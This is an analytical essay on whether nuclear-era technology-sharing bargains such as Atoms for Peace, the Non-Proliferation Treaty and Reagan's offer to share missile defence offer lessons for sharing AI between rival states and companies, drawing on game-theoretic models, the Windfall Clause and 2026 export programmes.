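The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the United States no longer had a monopoly when it made its next offer. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that other countries would eventually learn to make bombs too. He proposed that the leading nuclear governments give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming.

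Eisenhower stressed that contributions could start small, and that nobody had to set up a worldwide inspection system first. Neither superpower would have to make a large concession and then wait for the other's, as the 1946 plans had required. The proposal was also much less demanding, since no nuclear power had to give up its weapons.

Soviet leaders were sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly because they did not want the United States to dominate nuclear energy abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its task was to promote peaceful nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Suppliers also made their own deals. American officials reported cooperation agreements with 39 countries in a statement from this period, archived by the advocacy group ICAAD.

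The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made civilian nuclear aid part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The superpowers had reason to take them seriously because American intelligence had judged that several of them could build a bomb within a decade.

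Under the final treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them and to accept IAEA inspections. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers also agree to pursue disarmament, a promise that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) includes in the treaty's core bargain.

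Some scholars deny that this was a trade. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced weapons, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But Swango also reports that governments said they could not join without getting something in return. The link tightened after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, when most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements.

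The superpowers may have been able to agree only because neither could hope to dominate the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work in which Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### What the suppliers gained

Civilian aid gave suppliers influence over countries that might otherwise have built bombs. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 31 countries that ran nuclear power stations but only twelve that made fuel for the most common type of reactor. A government that bought a reactor usually had to keep buying fuel, and the seller could cut off the supply.

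American officials recognised early that supplying nuclear technology could give them influence over other countries' programmes. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council predicted that American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards, the checks that stop them from diverting material to weapons. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign programmes. In 1978 the United States began to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Soviet Union also used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes.

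Suppliers had aims besides stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers used them to strengthen allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices. A supplier could therefore improve its strategic position even if its aid did not restrain the recipient.

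### Did civilian aid slow weapons programmes or help them?

Civilian aid can help a country build a bomb, because reactors produce plutonium and the people who run them learn useful skills. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian cooperation made countries more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Miller cites two similar results. Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to "sensitive" aid, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and Brown and Kaplow linked it to the IAEA's technical help with nuclear fuel.

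Miller himself looked only at programmes to generate electricity, and found no clear link. The table gives his main comparisons, which begin in 1954.

| Outcome | Without a nuclear energy programme | With one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
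| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

These percentages rest on very few cases, one country for the 0.17% and four for the 0.51%. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with a working or unfinished reactor had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never sought the bomb. Among those that did, only Argentina already had a working power station.

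Miller gives much of the credit to the suppliers. A nuclear energy programme attracts scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies and is vulnerable to sanctions. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted exports of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Governments that want a bomb may have a better chance of getting one without building power stations. Israel secretly built a reactor with French help, and American intelligence underestimated Iraq's programme partly because it expected Iraq to need a power reactor first.

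Fuhrmann and Miller measure different things, so both could be right. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. Governments that already want a bomb may also ask for more help, in which case their interest in a bomb partly explains the aid. The evidence fits the explanation that skills and sensitive technology make a bomb easier to build, while a power industry that depends on foreign fuel gives a government something to lose if it pursues one.

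### A model of the bargain

Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model of this kind of bargain in an AI race, in a draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Two states, a leader and a laggard, compete over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay 1 to do research, which has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery builds on the last, and a state's knowledge is the number of discoveries it has. An ordinary discovery is worth α per round to the leader while the laggard lacks it, and α/2 per round to each state once both have it.

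Any new discovery may be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take. The winner gains τ in every later round, and the other state loses κ.

Research can also cause an accident or other failure, in which case both states lose λ, no matter which one caused it. Discoveries that the leader hands over carry no such risk, because the leader has already tested them.

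Under the pact, the laggard gives up research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, the pact ends for good and the two states race.

No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because either side loses by breaking it. A laggard would lose the discoveries it gets for free and have to fund its own. If the leader broke the pact, it would face a rival still close enough to win, and a second research programme that could cause accidents.

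Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology. The gap would grow until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would expect this and start racing before it was too late, so the leader might never make the offer. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a broken promise. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

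### How large a gap allows a deal?

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is "neither too large nor too small". A laggard that is close behind prefers to race, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear and so doesn't share its discoveries.

This result holds only when discoveries come quickly, each has a small chance of being the breakthrough, and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, any large enough gap prevents a race, and if they are worth too much, no gap prevents one.

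In one of the paper's examples, research has a 40% chance each round of producing a discovery, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per round. The winner gets 1 per round and the loser gets −4. Each state's research causes expected damage of 0.25 per round to both states, and a payoff one round later is worth 95% as much. Handing over an old discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later round, or about 8.6 in today's terms. Winning rather than losing is worth 5 in every later round, or 95 in today's terms.

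The table shows what these values imply under the model's rules, and its pattern matches Stafford and Trager's graph. A positive number means that a state does better by keeping the pact than by starting a race.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the pact | Leader's gain from the pact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | The laggard races |
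| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | The pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

The pact works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, and even then the leader gains little. Two governments that misjudged the gap by one discovery could miss the deal. Lower stakes would not help. If the loser lost 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear.

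The pact can work even with some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, that research may still not be worth the expense when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on a fixed schedule. But in each of these cases only one state is unable to see what the other is doing, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

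Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their model. The superpowers made an offer because some countries were close to a bomb, and most others were far enough away to prefer help with nuclear energy. But the bomb already existed in 1968, whereas in the AI version the laggard has to let its rival reach the breakthrough first, and the pact doesn't limit how the winner uses it. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, so it cannot show whether a laggard that feared for its survival would attack instead. Such a laggard would probably want a promise of restraint as well as the technology.

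### Would the bargain work for AI?

Several writers want to copy the nuclear arrangements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Robinson's proposal for an international AI agency by 2028, starting with talks between the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the treaty and the IAEA as models for controlling the computing power behind AI.

One difficulty is separating useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. The line was never sharp for nuclear technology, and Baruch warned that new discoveries might move it. Experts in 1946 believed they could "denature" reactor fuel so that it couldn't be used in a bomb, but this turned out to be impossible. Still, a nuclear supplier can sell fuel without selling an enrichment plant. With AI, a model that finds software flaws for the people who repair them can also find them for an attacker.

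The pact in the model avoids this problem by sorting discoveries by age instead of by use. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. However, AI systems can do research, so a laggard could use last year's systems to close the gap. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in a moderately hostile rivalry, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, which gives the leader another reason to worry about sharing too much. The leader could instead let the laggard use its systems remotely without revealing how they work.

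Even safety technology can be hard to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

AI also lacks a good equivalent of fissile material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the intangibility of software among the main objections to an IAEA for AI. Advanced chips are the closest substitute, since they are physical objects that few companies can make. But a nuclear power station needs fresh fuel, which gives the supplier lasting leverage over its customer, while a chip keeps working for years after delivery. A chip that runs a hospital's software can also help train a dangerous model without alteration,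 whereas reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb.

Remote access to computing power is more like fuel, because the provider can end it at any time. Knowledge is the least like fuel because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, whoever receives it once can keep it, use it and pass it on.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology, where reactors run for decades, so a treaty could leave its technical details to agreements that are easier to update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did this with inspections, whose details each country settled with the IAEA. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful,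 so a state that is behind might never feel that it had enough.

In Stafford and Trager's model, a breakthrough that seems close can break the pact. Fast progress alone does not, because the leader shares more often. In the example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and the leader can expect to need about 25 rounds if it does research alone. If the chance were 30%, the expected wait would fall to about eight rounds and no gap would work, because the leader would share only at a gap of three or less and the laggard would stay out of the race only at a gap of five or more. States that want this kind of bargain over AI may therefore have to strike it while both still think the breakthrough is a long way off.

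## What the United States, China and AI companies now offer to share

Governments and companies may share AI to win allies, who then buy their technology and side with them in disputes. They may also share it in return for a rival accepting limits on its own AI work, as the nuclear powers did with reactors. Or they may want to make their lead less threatening, so that those behind have less reason to race or attack. The largest offers of late 2026 mostly help to win allies, and they require much less of the recipient than the nuclear bargain did.

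### The American export programme

The United States offers to sell its partners complete AI systems. Executive Order 14320 required the Commerce Department to promote them abroad, partly so that other countries would rely less on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies put together these packages, which have five layers: chips and data centres, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

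Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. No group may include a member or subcontractor from a "country of concern", a legal category that covers China. Groups also may not use an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from such a country. A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

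American officials present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The sellers may also get faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, but the government guarantees neither these benefits nor the licences themselves.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reports delays and some confusion in the rollout. Companies still submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI ("super intelligence") Exports Program. From 30 November, companies could apply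 for help with a single deal without offering all five layers, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

These numbers are counts of sellers. A group could apply without a foreign buyer, so 33 packages do not mean that 33 countries want one. The government hopes the world's AI infrastructure will run on "American technology, standards, and values", as a Commerce under secretary put it in an International Trade Administration press release. It is too early to tell whether the programme is bringing that about.

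Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would then help exporters without winning the United States any new influence. The call for proposals partly addresses this by favouring markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the department designates every proposal it judges to be in the national interest, without ranking them. The criticism will be hard to dismiss until the government can identify buyers who changed their minds.

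The United States has already used access to chips to reward an ally. It relaxed its limits on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department also launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

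### China's open models and its new organisation

Chinese companies give away much of what American companies sell. In November the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt such a model on their own machines. The companies can still earn money by running the models for customers who lack the hardware.

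Many developers have accepted China's offer of open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

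Developers in South Korea, an American ally, have shifted quickly toward Chinese models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023, and American models were the base for 35.9%, down from 79.5% in 2023.

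These figures reached the public through Chinese state media, and they measure popularity among people who want open models. One developer can download a model many times. Chinese models also processed more than four times as much text as American ones in a week of October on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. But OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claimed that businesses were adopting Chinese open models more slowly than the best closed ones. (Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

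The Chinese government adds training and diplomacy. In his July speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run jointly with six regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The day before, representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, when China ratified the agreement, its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New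 World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks the popularity of open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She sees WAICO as another way to draw developing countries towards it. But China's earlier attempts to found organisations that govern technology have not been especially successful, and in July she wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO was gaining ground.

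The main objection to open weights is that they spread dangerous abilities, since users can train away a downloaded model's safeguards. Those safeguards may also be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. People's Daily emphasises that open weights let users keep their data private and give poorer countries advanced AI cheaply. Those benefits are real, but they don't prevent criminals from misusing the models.

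Chinese officials also seem worried about foreign access to the country's best models. In July they discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

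In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the government would oversee companies that transfer the technology itself or install it on servers abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to keep releasing open models and licensing them overseas. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster assured companies that they could keep selling "as usual", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

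Beijing would therefore regulate sharing that it cannot undo, but not sharing that it can stop at any time. Although it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, the new rules make it less certain that the next one will be free.

### Deals between companies and countries

Companies also make their own agreements with governments. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres at home and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, OpenAI asked its partners to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to host a large data centre in Abu Dhabi and to invest in the American part of the project. OpenAI thus gained money, electricity and a government with a stake in its success.

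Alibaba gained a different kind of partner in Singapore. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, which People's Daily reports was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can keep running Sea-Lion whatever Alibaba does next, but the next version can benefit from Alibaba's latest work only if Alibaba keeps publishing it.

A company can keep a promise of access to its models only if its government allows it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October). One article in Just Security called the breadth of the order "unprecedented". Another found that unpredictable American export policy was leading India to avoid relying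 too heavily on American technology.

This is a disadvantage for the United States, which is asking other countries, through its export programme, to run their hospitals, banks and ministries on American systems. Buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers or by keeping an open model in reserve, and that model would most likely be Chinese.

### Paying a rival to stop

None of these offers involves asking a rival to limit its own AI work. The American programme excludes China, and if it succeeds, Chinese leaders may see a bloc forming against them.

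The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States give rival states narrow AI models that are much more useful for defence than for attack. In return, those states would promise to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for instance by stealing the weights of the best American models. The United States could then slow down and spend more time on safety, because nobody would be close behind. Allies would get a separate deal. Taiwan, for example, might receive money and stronger military protection in return for securing the supply of chips and tightening export controls.

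The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. The United States could limit how much power it gives away by offering models one to three generations old, monitoring their use, slowing them down, or providing computing power only for running models, not training them.

Each of these limits also makes the offer less attractive. A country that gives up its most advanced AI programme gives up a source of power, and the essay argues that ordinary benefits probably would not persuade China to do so. The commitment problem also arises, and the essay warns that China might attack American data centres rather than trust the deal. The United States might therefore have to offer China some say over how it uses its most advanced systems. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to this, but China may not accept a smaller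 offer.

Anthropic would rather the United States first secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects safety talks with China to go best when that lead is large. A large lead would strengthen the American position in such talks, but in Stafford and Trager's model of the nuclear bargain, a leader that is far ahead often stops sharing because it has little left to fear. If Chinese leaders expect this, they have a reason to refuse any deal that would let the gap grow.

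### What the recipient can keep

A rival that stops its own AI work in exchange for access to the leader's model needs to know what it will have left if the leader withdraws that access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's project is worth 10 a year and would take two years to restart. The leader offers remote access to a defensive model worth 12 a year for as long as the project stays closed. The rival gains 2 a year while the deal lasts. If the leader cuts off access, the rival has neither the model nor the project for two years and loses 20, so the deal has to last ten years for the rival to break even. If there is a fixed chance each year that the leader will end the deal, the rival should accept only if that chance is below 10%.

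Now suppose the leader sends the weights of a new model every year. The newest is worth 12, last year's 6, and the one before that 3. If the deliveries stop, the rival can use its old models while it rebuilds, so it loses 4 in the first year and 7 in the second, 11 in all. It can accept a yearly risk of up to 18% that deliveries stop.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests moving in small, reversible steps, so that China might halt its programme without dismantling it. If this cut the time China needed to restart to one year, China would need less trust under either kind of sharing.

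| What the leader provides | Time to restart the project | Rival's loss if the leader stops | Highest yearly risk the rival can accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote access | Two years | 20 | 10% |
| New weights every year | Two years | 11 | 18% |
| Remote access | One year | 10 | 20% |
| New weights every year | One year | 4 | 50% |

The leader faces the opposite danger if it hands over everything at once, because the rival can then keep the weights and continue its project, and the leader has nothing left to withhold. Yearly deliveries avoid this because a rival that cheated would lose the next model. Delivering chips is riskier for the leader than delivering the weights of a narrow model, because the rival could use the chips to restart the project it had agreed to stop.

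Remote access is less effective at winning allies because buyers such as India notice that the provider can cut it off. If the leader uses remote access to compensate rivals, the ability to cut it off is useful to the leader but makes the offer harder to believe. It probably works best to combine remote access with things the recipient keeps, so that the recipient could survive a broken promise but would lose too much by cheating.

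The essay admits that a shift in power could still undo even a well-designed deal late in the race.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make their lead less threatening by promising to share the profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack use a model of an AI race to work out when companies would sign.

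In the model, each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI without any precautions. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. A company does not mind losing if e is 0, while losing is as bad as disaster if e is 1.

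Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from losing, where e is enmity. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

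The clause makes losing less painful because the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Companies may value the donations less than their own profits, and the model includes this as "donation enmity". If donation enmity is 0.25, companies regard donating the prize as a quarter as bad as disaster, and pledging two-thirds of the prize is just enough to make full safety the leader's best choice.

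| | Without a clause | With a pledge of two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Both companies do better, even though the winner gives away most of the prize. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that no company could benefit from the safer race without signing.

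Companies can also sign before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' standard example, there are two companies, enmity is 0.5, and each company's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster without a clause. Both companies would pledge the entire prize if donation enmity were no higher than about 0.4. Companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, whether from more competitors, closer capabilities or higher enmity.

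Bova and colleagues' formulas suggest that a company would often want to withdraw from an early pledge after learning who is ahead, though they also conclude that this would be rare and that the pledge is therefore credible. A leader whose advantage is at least e is already fully safe without the clause, so the clause only costs it money. This happens 56% of the time in the standard example. The clause is still attractive to a leader with a close rival.

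The model also assumes that the winner pays what it pledged. In the example with the two-thirds pledge, a winner that kept everything would get 1 instead of 0.83. Bova and colleagues accept that a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A company could make its pledge easier to believe by giving some of its shares to an independent charity before the race is over, because the charity would then already own part of the windfall.

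## Reagan's offer to share missile defence, and defensive technology for AI

A leader can also reassure a rival by helping it defend itself. In the earlier example, the weaker side's chance of winning a war falls to 15% tomorrow. If the leader supplied defences that kept that chance at 30%, war tomorrow would be worth 20 to the weaker side instead of 5, and the leader's promise would need only a two-in-three chance of holding, down from five in six. But the defences help only if the leader cannot disable or bypass them.

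President Reagan made the best-known offer of this kind. In *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, Reagan (1983) announced a research programme on weapons that could shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Reagan said the United States did not want military superiority, but admitted that defences could look aggressive if a country also had offensive weapons. He did not yet offer to share the defences.

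At a White House meeting on 6 June 1986, Reagan asked his advisers to think of anything they could offer to show that the United States did not want to be able to strike first. He suggested inviting Soviet officials to watch missile defence tests, and making the defence available to them and the world once it worked. This account comes from a note by his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

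Reagan's officials could not find a safe way to share missile defence. One adviser had proposed that the two superpowers jointly control the defences in space. Poindexter, the national security adviser, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Soviet Union might secretly disable such a system or learn how to beat it. Any better plan had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority, obey American rules on technology transfer, and give away nothing that would help an attacker. These requirements conflict, because a rival that can inspect a defence closely enough to trust it also learns about its weaknesses.

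### Gorbachev's answer at Reykjavik

Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon he offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the missile defence project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

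The next morning Reagan gave a better reason to believe him. He said the United States would share out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session). But Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, and in the final session he said space defences were about ten years away. A later president would have had to keep the promise, and by then the United States might have had a working shield and little reason to share it. Reagan gave up nothing at the time by making the offer, whereas the export bans that Gorbachev mentioned were already in force.

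In the last session, the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records. But Gorbachev insisted that for ten years both sides test the space-based parts of any missile defence only in laboratories. Reagan refused the deal because he had publicly promised Americans that he would not give up SDI and expected to be badly hurt at home if he did.

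Weinberger complained at a later meeting that the United States had offered to share its missile defences and to wait ten years before deploying them, and had been "scorned" (State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*). By February 1987 Reagan was considering putting the defences under international control, an idea his officials compared with the Baruch Plan. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Poindexter's successor, Carlucci, saw the same difficulty as before, which was that Soviet experts would need to check that nobody had rigged the system. They would probably need access to its programming, and could use what they learned to defeat it. They might also discover how well American satellites could detect a missile launch.

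### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in response and everyone may end up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States are safest when defence has the advantage and everyone can see which weapons are defensive. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, applies both of Jervis's questions to AI.

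SDI made the second question hard to answer, because even a device that can only shoot down missiles can help its owner attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower has 900 warheads in silos on land and 100 on submarines that nobody can find, and that each warhead that gets through can destroy one warhead in a silo. Without shields, a state that strikes first can destroy the silos, but the other side's submarines will still hit it with 100 warheads, which is a good reason not to attack.

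Now give one state a shield that can stop 100 warheads. If the rival attacks with everything, 900 warheads get through and the shield has hardly helped. But if the owner attacks first, its shield can stop all 100 of the warheads that survive. *A shield too weak to protect its owner from a surprise attack may be strong enough to protect it from retaliation.*

American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), quotes a 1983 intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened retaliatory strike. Soviet leaders drew the same conclusion about SDI and accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate.

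Sharing the shield would not have solved this problem. If both sides in the example had a shield, 900 of the attacker's warheads would still get through and destroy the silos, and the attacker's own shield would stop the 100 warheads launched from the other side's submarines, so both sides would have a reason to strike first. Cutting both arsenals in half would make a successful first strike easier, since only 50 warheads would survive it and a shield half the size could stop them.

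This helps explain why Gorbachev cared so much about one word. He told Reagan that the tests could lead to a system that let the United States destroy Soviet nuclear forces. Reagan answered that by then there would be no offensive weapons left. Reagan was right about the end of the ten years, but during the cuts a country that had finished its tests could have broken its promise and deployed a shield when it would be most useful for an attack.

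On Jervis's other question, American planners set a demanding test. A paper on the Reagan Library's website (2025) required a defence that the United States could maintain and strengthen so that the Soviet Union would find it too expensive, difficult or unattractive to overcome. Expense matters because an attacker can build more missiles if each one costs less than stopping it.

### What the programme did to Soviet policy

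Two days after Reykjavik, Reagan's staff claimed that SDI had brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations and made it discuss deep cuts seriously (the State Department's *Editorial Note*). A RAND study for the Air Force also concluded that the programme had put the United States in its strongest arms control bargaining position since the early 1960s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes it played some role in ending the Cold War (Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*).

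Podvig gives a different account, based on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. The Soviet government at first tried to match SDI. In July 1985 it approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, which included many older projects for which the defence industry saw a chance to get more money. After Reykjavik the leadership looked for ways to defeat a missile shield instead. Engineers planned missiles with engines that burned for a shorter time, warheads that could manoeuvre, and a missile that split into as many as ten upper stages so that the shield would have more targets early in the flight. Most of these countermeasures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. Knowing that they could build them, Soviet leaders stopped insisting on limits to SDI and in 1987 signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

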